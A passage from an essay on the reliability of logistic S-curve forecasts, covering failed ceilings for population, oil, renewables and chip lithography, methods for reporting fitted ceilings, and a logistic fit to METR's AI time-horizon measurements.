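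Modis attributes the levelling-off to "subconscious collective concern", through which society limits threats to itself. The forecast doesn't depend on this explanation, and its success is little evidence that the explanation is right. Changes in behaviour and a shrinking number of uninfected people at high risk could also have caused the levelling-off.

### Milestones in the history of the universe

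Modis's most ambitious forecast was a reply to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who argues that technological change is accelerating towards a "Singularity" around 2045. Kurzweil had used data that Modis compiled on the major turning points since the Big Bang, and Modis fitted a different curve to the same data.

Modis collected 302 events from 15 timelines and grouped those with similar dates into 28 milestones. The last four are the industrial revolution; modern physics; DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy; and the internet and the human genome, which he dates to 1995. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change is inversely proportional to that time.

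The amount of change per milestone had grown roughly exponentially. That growth could continue, or it could be the rising half of a logistic life cycle, which peaks and then declines. Modis fitted both curves and calculated from each when the next milestones would occur.

| Milestone | Logistic life cycle | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
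| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential version has failed. It predicted a milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's own date of 2045. Modis acknowledged that his exponential brought the Singularity forward by about 20 years and that the uncertainty could easily be larger than that.

It also doesn't confirm the logistic version, which can't be tested until about 2033. A milestone in exactly that year would still be weak evidence, because the last two intervals in his list are 50 and 45 years, and repeating the latest one gives 2040. The logistic forecast becomes clearly different from that simple extrapolation only with the longer gaps it predicts after 2078.

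Deciding what counts as a milestone will be harder still. In 2012, Modis argued that the exponential forecast looked wrong because no obvious candidate had appeared. Many people would now nominate recent AI systems. If we date that milestone to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 13 years later than the exponential forecast and 11 years earlier than the logistic one. But under Modis's definition, the change a milestone brings depends on how long the next one takes to arrive, so we can't measure how much change AI has brought until a comparable milestone follows.

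Modis acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent, that he supplied the dates for one himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also suggests that recent milestones may only seem crowded together because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, there is no acceleration for either curve to describe. He nevertheless used the symmetry of the fitted curve, which peaks in the mid-1990s, to infer that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years.

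### What would count against the law?

Modis recognizes that failed forecasts are awkward for someone who believes in a natural law. He wrote in 2007 that "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law." He again answers that only an event without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, can excuse a failed forecast. He maintains that under natural circumstances "no niche in nature was ever left partially completed."

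This would be a strict test if he applied it consistently, but he has other ways to explain a miss. He attributed the extra Nobel laureates to bad luck, and he could apply his exception for a new species to Microsoft. When the world went on burning more coal than Marchetti's lines predicted, he described the gap as "a source of pressure to the system" that environmentalists would probably express. He also argues that American society keeps road deaths near 24 per 100,000 people a year, the level around which they had fluctuated since the mid-1920s. Deaths fell after 1980, which he attributes to people flying instead of driving.

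Any of these explanations could be true. But if growth can stop early, continue past the ceiling or move away from the curve for decades without counting as evidence against the law, then the law rules out none of the outcomes a forecaster would want to know about.

For a fair test, the forecaster must state in advance the measure, the ceiling, the date, the expected error and what kind of change would void the forecast. The internet forecast comes closest, because Modis named the measure, the ceilings and a period of ten years. Although he criticized Kurzweil's supporters for neglecting uncertainty, he gave no margin of error in the 2012 chapter. Still, the share of people online in the rest of the world is now more than twice his ceiling. Cheap smartphones may have contributed to the growth, but by his own standard they don't excuse the error, because many powerful new products also appeared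 in the internet's early years.

Modis could still reply that the niche was larger than he thought and that internet use will eventually follow a logistic curve to somewhere near 100%. That may well happen. It would preserve the law, but he would have to concede that the early data did not show the size of the niche, which a forecaster needs to know.

Modis also has an argument for low ceilings that requires no curve fitting. He claims that growth can't seriously affect society until it has reached about 10% of its final level, so anything that already matters can grow only about tenfold more. He estimates that American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population had reached between 7 and 13% of their ceilings when their growth began to have a large impact. But he calculated those percentages from ceilings he had fitted or assumed himself, so the examples can't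 show that ceilings are usually so close. For transistors, he allowed at most three more doublings, and any number is 12.5% of what it becomes after three doublings.

Modis's thousands of fits could be used to test how well the logistic forecasts, whether or not it is a law of nature. If his error ranges are right, about one outcome in twenty should fall outside the 95% range, and forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. His forecasts for internet use, Nobel laureates, Microsoft's revenue and the world's use of coal and oil were all too low. Four cases are only weak evidence, especially as critics tend to pick out failures, but a complete list of his past forecasts and their outcomes would settle the question.

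## Which other forecast ceilings were passed?

Other forecasters besides Marchetti and Modis announced limits that were later passed. Their forecasts covered the American population, oil production, wind and solar power, and the smallest features that chip makers can print with light. These four cases are well known because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. They also can't show that forecasters usually set ceilings too low, since any ceiling that growth has passed was too low by definition. But the forecasters relied on quite different kinds of evidence, so the cases do show several ways such forecasts can go wrong.

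### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the 13 American censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give its equation as

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313 x)),

where y is the population in millions and x, to match their figures, is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197 million. The equation puts the inflection point in 1914, only four years after the last census in the data, when the population stood at 47% of the fitted ceiling.

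The forecast was close at first, 1.6% too high for 1920 and 0.3% too low for 1930. For 1940 it was almost 4% too high, and Pearl and his co-authors didn't know whether this was a passing fluctuation or the start of a new trend. They had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there were no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, and had promised to fit a new curve if they saw signs of such a change. They then fitted a new curve, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million.

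The table compares both curves with the census counts in *U.S. Population Data*, a page from Texas A&M University's mathematics department. All figures are in millions. The counts from 1950 onwards include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
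| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The population passed both ceilings during the 1960s, and by 2000 it was 43% above the original one. The revision made the forecast worse. It used 30 more years of data, but the latest of those years included the Depression, when growth was unusually slow.

Counting errors can't explain the miss. The original curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and a 1% error in any one of them would have moved the ceiling by no more than about 4%. By Debecker and Modis's half-curve rule, a record this accurate of about half the curve should give the ceiling to within 20%.

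The American population grew by 7% in the 1930s and by more than 18% in the 1950s, mainly because people had far more children after the Second World War. A logistic curve can't reproduce this rebound, because its percentage growth always falls.

*U.S. Population Data* also includes a logistic curve fitted to all the counts up to 2000, with a ceiling of 443 million. The curve starts at 7.8 million in 1790, about twice the true figure, so it matches the recent counts partly by fitting the early ones poorly. There is little reason to trust its ceiling more than the previous two.

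Forecasts of world population have a similar history. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others proposed a series of maximum world populations, and growth passed each "without pause". In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve with no ceiling to two thousand years of population estimates, but that didn't work either, because it implied an infinite population by late 2026.

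### Oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, started from the fixed amount of oil in the ground rather than estimating a ceiling from the growth record. Yearly production must begin at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under its graph equals the total amount ever extracted. Anyone who knows this total can sketch plausible curves for future production. If the running total follows a logistic curve, its ceiling L is the total that will ever be extracted, and yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when half of that total has been extracted.

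Hubbert took the total from geologists. One of them, L. G. Weeks, had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields, which made 150 billion. Americans had extracted about 53 billion barrels by the end of 1955, so they would reach the halfway mark of 75 billion after another 22 billion. At slightly more than the 1955 rate of 2.4 billion a year, that would take eight or nine years and put the peak around 1965.

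The forecast that made Hubbert famous used a larger total. According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, he thought 150 billion barrels was too low, given how fast the technology was improving, and "arbitrarily added" another 50 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* reports that with 200 billion barrels he expected production to peak in 1970, at 3 billion barrels a year. Production did peak in 1970, 14 years after his forecast, but at 3.5 billion barrels, so his estimate of the peak was about 14% too low.

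Production then fell to about half its 1970 level by 2008. For most of this time, Hubbert's forecast looked like one of the best in the history of energy. But drillers learned to extract oil from shale and similar dense rock by drilling sideways through it and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid, and production passed the 1970 record in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 13.7 million barrels a day, more than 40% above the 1970 level. The agency expects a slightly higher figure for 2026.

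A symmetrical curve with Hubbert's larger total and his 1970 peak would put production in 2025 at about 1.1 million barrels a day, a twelfth of the actual figure. Alaska and the Gulf, where companies found a lot of oil after 1956, don't account for the difference. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) attributes 11.3 million barrels a day to the other states. At the 2025 rate, the country takes ten years to extract the 50 billion barrels that Hubbert added as a margin.

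Hubbert's paper contained an example of how this could happen. Oil production in Illinois peaked a few years after 1905, when geologists had found most of the fields they could detect from the surface, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937, companies began to explore with the seismograph, which reveals rock structures underground, and by 1940 production had reached a second and considerably higher peak. Hubbert expected a third, because nobody had yet explored the deeper rocks. His argument about the area under the curve allows for several peaks but not for a larger total. His reserve estimates counted only oil "producible by methods now in use", and those methods later changed.

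Hubbert used a world total of 1,250 billion barrels. This figure was already unstable, since he had to raise Weeks's recent estimate for the Middle East from 155 to 375 billion. Sandberg and colleagues report that he expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and they plot many later predictions of an imminent peak. Production has kept rising, and world oil use reached a new record in 2025. Sandberg and colleagues point out that not all of these predictions came from fitting a sigmoid directly, so curve fitting can't be blamed for all of them.

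Hubbert's basic argument still holds. The Earth contains a finite amount of oil, and production must eventually fall, either because oil becomes too expensive to extract or because people stop wanting it. The failed forecasts show only that neither had happened by the predicted dates.

### Wind and solar power

*Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) fitted logistic curves to the world's installed wind and solar capacity up to 2015. It concluded that combined capacity would level off around 2030 at about 1.6 terawatts, or 1.8 terawatts at most. It called this an early warning that countries would miss their climate targets.

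The table compares their ceilings with the capacity at the end of 2025, as given in *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Capacities are in gigawatts, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Installed 2015 | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflection point | Installed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 433 | 640–832 | 2013–2015 | 1,291 |
| Solar | 229 | 314–397 | 2013–2014 | 2,397 |
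| Both, fitted together | 662 | 1,218–1,633 | 2015–2017 | 3,688 |

Five years before growth was forecast to stop, the combined capacity was twice the most optimistic ceiling. Solar capacity was six times the top of its range. The world added 514 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, more than the fitted ceiling for total solar capacity.

All three inflection points fall within about two years of the end of the data, as usually happens when a record is too short. The solar fit puts the peak in yearly additions in 2013 or 2014. But Hansen and colleagues' appendix lists additions of 38 gigawatts in 2013, 40 in 2014 and 51 in 2015. Wind power additions were rising too.

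Their main evidence was that percentage growth had fallen. For wind, the decline was statistically significant. For solar, there was no overall trend, but growth had dropped sharply after 2010. They took such a drop as "a clear indication" of logistic growth. Percentage growth does always fall in logistic growth, but it also falls when a quantity rises by the same amount every year and never reaches a ceiling. Wind growth did keep slowing, from 17% in 2015 to an average of about 12% a year over the next decade. Solar growth averaged 26% a year over the same period, only slightly below its 2015 rate of 29%.

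The study also contained signs that the ceilings were unreliable. The separate ranges for wind and solar add up to 954 to 1,229 gigawatts, which barely overlaps with the range from fitting the combined total. When Hansen and colleagues added the industry's forecasts up to 2020 to the data, the solar ceiling rose to between 665 and 851 gigawatts, entirely above the first range. If five more years of moderately optimistic forecasts can double a ceiling, its original confidence interval was far too narrow.

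Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, criticized the study within a year. Adding one data point, for 2016, markedly changed the logistic fit to solar capacity. When he fitted the logarithms of the data instead, the extra year made almost no difference. Rypdal considered this the better method because market fluctuations tend to grow in proportion to the market. He concluded that the existing data couldn't distinguish logistic from exponential growth. When he fitted a logistic curve to the combined consumption of wind and solar power, the ceiling was too high to matter in practice.

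Hansen and Aksnes (2017) replied in *Interactive comment on Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector* that the 2016 figures strengthened the evidence of slowing growth, but they agreed that the uncertainties were huge and that "only future data will provide the answer". The journal turned down Rypdal's manuscript, but he published related work the next year. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) compares the exponential and logistic models with a power law, in which growth slows but has no limit.

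Hansen and colleagues did discuss reasons why growth might stop. One is that solar panels all produce at the same hours, so each new one lowers the midday price of electricity and makes the next a worse investment. This effect is real and may yet limit solar power in some markets. But they acknowledged that their data couldn't show whether this effect or any other had caused the slowdown, and they didn't estimate the level at which it would stop growth.

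The International Energy Agency's (IEA) solar projections, often mentioned alongside such failures, were far too low, but they weren't logistic fits and didn't imply a ceiling on capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a well-known chart by A. E. Hoekstra, in which successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* show annual solar installations levelling off while actual installations keep rising. (The post wrongly attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization".) The projections came from scenarios, which work out what would happen under stated policies and costs. If the world installs the same amount of solar power every year, total capacity keeps growing. The chart is evidence that experts underestimated solar power, but it isn't evidence about the reliability of fitted curves.

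### Printing chips with light

Forecast ceilings based on physics rather than fitted curves have also been passed. In optical lithography, chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens onto silicon. Because light can't print arbitrarily fine lines, many engineers from the 1970s onwards expected the process to reach its limit soon. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) studied its "unexpectedly long old age", which contradicted the idea that a technology's limits can be predicted from the technology itself.

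The usual formula for the width w of the narrowest printable line is

w = cλ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and c depends on the rest of the process. With a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.35 and a c of 0.8, the narrowest line is about 1,000 nanometres wide. If the wavelength is 193 nanometres, the aperture 0.75 and c 0.4, it is about 100 nanometres. Each of these changes is only about twofold, but together they improve the result almost tenfold.

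The formula was right throughout, but the forecasts were wrong because engineers treated its inputs as nearly fixed. Lens makers built lenses with wider apertures than anyone had thought practical, and the chip makers who used the machines learned to control their processes more tightly, which lowered c. Henderson's study traces the supposed physical limit to such assumptions about components and users.

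The expected limit of optical lithography moved several times. According to SemiWiki, a trade blog, companies developed X-ray lithography because they assumed that light could not print features below 250 nanometres. Resor, writing in a trade magazine, describes a later industry plan that put the end of optical lithography at about 100 nanometres and named four possible successors, but he says the plan "didn't last long". Manufacturers then made several more generations of chips with 193-nanometre light, partly by printing a single layer in more than one step.

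The mistake was costly. Pease, an electrical engineer, notes that researchers had used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide as early as 1960. In the 1970s and 1980s, several chip makers spent many millions of dollars on electron-beam and X-ray lithography, mainly because both offered finer resolution, but neither displaced light. The false limit was only part of the reason these investments failed. SemiWiki also blames the X-ray machines' need for a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, as their source, and electron beams fine enough to be useful were too slow for mass production.

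Ordinary optical lithography did eventually run into difficulties. Since about 2019, manufacturers have printed the finest layers of their most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and needs mirrors instead of lenses. It is partly a matter of definition whether this is a new technology or another change of wavelength, and therefore whether optical lithography has reached its ceiling.

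### Different causes, different remedies

More data would have helped most with wind and solar power. The fits placed the inflection point at the end of a short record, and a few more years of data showed that it had not arrived. For the American population, 30 more years of data made the forecast worse, because the change that mattered came afterwards. Better production figures would not have helped Hubbert either, because his ceiling came from geology and depended on the drilling methods available. In 1956, it would have been more useful to ask how much oil lay in rock that those methods couldn't reach. In lithography, the engineers' limit applied to one design, with a given lens, light source and process. Even if it was exactly right for that design, it could have misled anyone who wanted to know how small chip features could become.

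Hansen and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to solar power in Europe, where growth had slowed sharply after 2012. The fitted ceiling was 95 to 104 gigawatts, and capacity had reached 97 by 2015, so growth appeared complete. According to IRENA's figures, European solar plants generated roughly 340 terawatt-hours in 2024. At the world's average output per gigawatt, this takes about 300 gigawatts of capacity, three times the ceiling. The fit used data from well past the inflection point, but the slowdown in those data was a real pause that ended when panels became cheaper and governments changed their policies.

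Some of the other ceilings in the same study have lasted. For nuclear power worldwide, the fit gave 364 to 376 gigawatts, and IRENA counts 407 in 2025, only 8% above the top of the range. For European hydropower, the fitted curve had levelled off by the 1980s, and Rypdal, who criticised the study, agrees that hydropower has little room left to grow in developed countries. Hansen and colleagues found these two cases encouraging, reporting that data from before 1985 would have predicted both ceilings to within 20%. But by 1985 hydropower was already close to its ceiling and nuclear power was near its inflection point.

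On a graph, European hydropower in 1985 and European solar power in 2015 look much alike, with a steep rise followed by a plateau, but the plateaus had different causes. Hydropower levelled off because engineers had already dammed most of the good sites, and no change in price or policy could create many more.

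## When do S-curve forecasts work?

S-curve forecasts can work when the forecaster knows something that the early growth record doesn't show. Sandberg and colleagues call giving up such forecasts a "trivial remedy", but accept that businesses and governments often have to act on weak evidence. They see knowledge of the field as the main remedy. A forecaster may know the ceiling from other sources, have good reason to think the mechanism will stay the same, or be able to learn from similar cases that have already run their course. Without such knowledge, it is safest to wait for data from well past the inflection point.

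### When the ceiling is known

If the ceiling is known, the forecaster only has to estimate when growth will approach it. In an epidemic, for example, the number of susceptible people sets an upper limit on infections. Or suppose 10% of households own a device, every household will eventually buy one, and the growth rate k is 0.4 per year. On a logistic curve, half of all households will own the device in ln(9)/0.4 years, or about 5.5. If the estimate of k is 10% too high, the forecast date is only half a year too early.

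In *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market* (2003), Bewley and Griffiths studied a product that met several of the conditions for a good forecast. Compact discs (CDs) went on sale in 1983, and over the following years their price relative to other formats changed little and no other major format appeared. They fitted 12 models to the share of recordings sold on CD, which can't exceed 100%, using annual data from 12 countries up to 1990, 1993 or 1996. They found the ceiling relatively simple to estimate with data up to 1996, but with data only up to 1990, it wasn't clear that the share had even reached its inflection point.

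Even in this favourable case, the estimated ceiling could depend heavily on the choice of model, and some logistic and Gompertz curves could level off above 100% unless the forecaster capped them. Downloads and streaming later pushed CDs into decline, which no curve fitted to the 1996 data could have shown.

Bewley and Griffiths (2001) used CD data from 12 countries to compare a Bayesian method with classical ones, using three versions of the logistic curve. The Bayesian forecasts were more accurate, and the width and asymmetry of their forecast ranges matched the outcomes better. Asymmetric ranges suit S-curves because early data usually rule out low ceilings more firmly than high ones.

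### Which curve forecasts best?

Meade and Islam compared 17 growth curves in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), using 25 records of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of data and tested its forecasts against the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the local logistic, which starts each forecast from the latest observation, did significantly better than more complicated models.

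One of the losing models was the flexible logistic, from the same family that Bewley and Griffiths preferred for CDs. They suggest that falling prices and new competing services affected telephone demand, and point out that the telephone graph Meade and Islam printed shows no clear S-shape. That may explain the difference, but it means that a curve's success with one product is weak evidence about how it will do with another. Young (1993), in *Technological Growth-Curves*, tested nine curves on many kinds of growth data and recommends using the characteristics of the data to choose a curve before fitting any. This at least stops the forecaster from picking whichever curve gives the most convenient ceiling.

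Whichever curve forecasters choose, they also need a range around its forecast. In *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995), Meade and Islam used simulated data to test three ways of calculating this range from a fitted curve. One approximates how errors in the parameters affect the forecast, another examines which combinations of parameters are plausible, and the third, bootstrapping, refits the curve to many artificial versions of the data. In *Prediction Intervals* (1998), Chatfield warns that such ranges tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests.

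### Does a simple exponential do better?

Some forecasters avoid having to estimate a ceiling by assuming that the recent percentage change will continue. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. At each past date, they took the average percentage change over the previous five years, extended it, and compared the result with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

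Cost forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to test this.

A forecast without bias can still miss by a lot. Farmer and Lafond found that the average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, a typical error ten years ahead is about five times as large as one year ahead. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, they had 33 years of changes to work with. Their full formula still gives a wide range for the price ten years later, from 9% to about 150% of its starting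 level, with a central forecast of 37%.

The results also look somewhat better than a forecaster at the time could have expected. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which ones those would be. They tested costs, so their results don't show how long adoption can keep growing exponentially.

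Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the law's forecasts using the production that later took place. Even with this information, the errors were highly correlated with those from extending the cost trend alone.

### Learning from countries further ahead

Some countries are much further along the curve for wind and solar power than the world as a whole. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) looks for countries where growth had already settled after its initial acceleration. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) uses such countries to forecast growth worldwide.

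Their model, PROLONG, uses k and the fastest yearly growth, G, instead of estimating the ceiling L directly. On a logistic curve, G equals kL/4. When Jakhmola and colleagues refitted curves to shorter and longer records, L changed greatly but G was fairly stable. This makes sense because if a country has been adding wind power at a steady pace for years, we can measure that pace even if nobody knows when it will slow.

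Jakhmola and colleagues then simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that adopted a technology at different times. Some countries followed one logistic curve and others followed two in succession, as when a new policy revives growth. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on these worlds to relate early national growth to later global growth, then applied it to real countries.

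The table shows forecasts of each technology's share of the world's electricity in 2023, using data up to 2015.

| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Recorded | 7% | 5.3% |

After only eight years, the exponential forecasts were about twice the recorded shares. The logistic forecast was closer for wind, but for solar it was less than a third of the recorded share, so neither simple curve was reliably better. PROLONG came much closer for both wind and solar, although the recorded share for wind fell just outside the range of 7.1 to 8.8% that was supposed to contain it half the time.

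Jakhmola and colleagues also tested the model on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. Over horizons of 1 to 30 years, its average percentage error was typically below 0.5, while exponential and logistic fits to global data often scored above 1.0. Under the usual definition of this measure, a forecast 1.7 times the true value scores 0.5 and a threefold error scores 1.0.

Jakhmola and colleagues tested their model on past data and chose between versions of it partly by how well they did in those tests, so its forecasts of the future may be less accurate. They acknowledge that forecasts based on planned projects are usually better for the next five years. The method still leaves the ceiling uncertain, and that uncertainty matters more for forecasts further ahead. For 2050, its 90% range for solar runs from about 10% to 47% of the world's electricity.

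Early adopters can also mislead if later ones differ from them, as with hybrid corn in Iowa and Louisiana.

### The airspeed record

Some trends do level off and stay there. In 1939, a propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h. Jets raised the record to 3,331 km/h by 1965 and 3,530 km/h in 1976. The 1976 record still stands for aircraft that take off under their own power.

Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so an engineer in 1939 could have correctly calculated that propeller aircraft would not go much faster. But the airspeed record for all aircraft went on to rise almost fivefold.

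For jets, one of the main difficulties is heat. Air that comes to rest against an aircraft warms to about

T(1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At the record speed and high altitude, this gives roughly 420°C. At twice that speed, the air would reach well over 1,500°C, far above the melting point of aluminium. Engineers knew this formula long before 1976 and could have used it to show that each further increase in speed would be harder and more expensive.

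But heat didn't set a fixed ceiling at 3,530 km/h. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have worked out the limit of the last generation of engines, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop the next one. A correct forecast needed both predictions, and the second was probably harder to make at the time.

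For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends *Lindy's law*, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In 1965, about 60 years after the first powered flights, the rule would have predicted roughly 60 more years of rising speed records. The record has risen by only 6% since then. One miss doesn't refute the rule, because its prediction is a median, so half of all trends should end sooner. But the miss does show how much a forecaster can gain from knowing about heat and defence budgets.

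### How to report a fitted ceiling

A forecaster who has only the growth record can still report what it shows about the ceiling, in five steps:

1. Run a rolling test.
2. Fit several families of curve, including one with no ceiling.
3. For a range of assumed ceilings, adjust the other parameters to get the best fit, and plot the remaining error against L.
4. Report all the ceilings that fit about equally well.
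5. If the curve with no ceiling is among them, report "no upper bound found".

Suppose a forecaster has eight yearly readings of 10, 15, 21, 33, 46, 60, 86 and 123. They come from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 and a growth rate of 0.4, with errors of up to 6% added, but the forecaster doesn't know this. Because the errors are percentages, the fits use the logarithms of the readings.

The rolling test gives these results for the logistic curve:

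| Data up to | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for year 8 (recorded: 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 630 | 131 |
| Year 6 | 170 | 97 |
| Year 7 | 260 | 109 |
| Year 8 | 490 | |

One low reading in year 6 cut the fitted ceiling from 630 to 170, and the next two readings almost tripled it. An estimate that moves this much is too unstable to publish as a single number.

Fitting a second family of curves makes the uncertainty even clearer. A Gompertz curve is the wrong one here, yet it fits all eight readings slightly better than the logistic, with a typical error of 3.1% compared with 3.4%. Its ceiling is above 500,000.

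The next table gives points for the plot of error against L, using logistic curves and an exponential.

| Assumed ceiling | Typical error | Sum of squared errors, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.8% | 3.0 |
| 225 | 5.1% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| None | 4.3% | 1.6 |

A common rule for deciding which ceilings fit about equally well accepts any whose sum of squared errors is less than 1 + F/(n − 3) times the lowest. Here n is the number of readings, and F comes from a standard statistical table. For eight readings and 95% confidence, F is 6.6, so the limit is about 2.3 times the lowest sum. Ceilings below about 225 fail this test, but every higher ceiling passes, and so does the exponential.

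If the range had been bounded at both ends, the forecaster could have summarized it by the ratio of those ends, as Karami and colleagues do. They caution that a narrow range may not contain the true value. The rule used here assumes independent errors and logistic growth, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The readings are more informative about the near future than about the ceiling. The accepted logistic curves and the exponential put the year 9 level between 135 and 179, and the true level is 154. A fair report of this series would give that range and say that the logistic ceiling is at least 225, with no upper bound found.

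## What happened when a logistic curve was fitted to AI progress?

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to a widely cited record of AI progress and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), used data from METR, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley that tests AI systems and had reported exponential growth. By May, METR had measured systems far above the ceiling the fitted curve implies.

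### How METR measures AI progress

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from a list, takes a person about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and had each AI system attempt each task about eight times.

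For each system, they then fitted the equation

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one system's success on tasks of different lengths. It isn't a growth curve and puts no ceiling on h.

The horizon is longer than the tasks a system can handle reliably, because it is set at a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If a system has a horizon of 60 minutes at 50% and 12 minutes at 80%, then under the equation it has about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task.

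Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. The horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, when GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. They were more confident in this trend than in any single horizon, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. An unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every system's horizon but leave the slope much the same.

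The horizon also depends on who is timed. On a few tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon in minutes is therefore meaningful only for a given set of tasks and workers.

Ge and colleagues write that METR had considered a sigmoid and placed its inflection point far in the future. They cite an appendix to METR's paper, but in the paper's first version that appendix contains no such fit and gives no date for an inflection point. METR notes there that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR did not rule out a plateau, but it had only 11 leading systems in its data and thought that adding parameters would probably overfit.

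### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They minimized the squared errors in the horizons rather than in their logarithms. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

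The paper does not state a ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Refitting the curve to METR's horizons for the 15 systems, with the same inflection date, gives a height of about 105 minutes on that date, and so a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or 3.5 hours. The refitted curve has an average squared error of 27.5, so it must be very close to the paper's curve. METR's line, refitted in the same way, has an error of 347.

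The table compares the two refitted curves with METR's horizons on its original set of tasks. (METR's paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, but its later lists give 92.)

| System | Released | METR's horizon | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-4 (later version) | Nov 2023 | 9 min | 10 min | 2 min |
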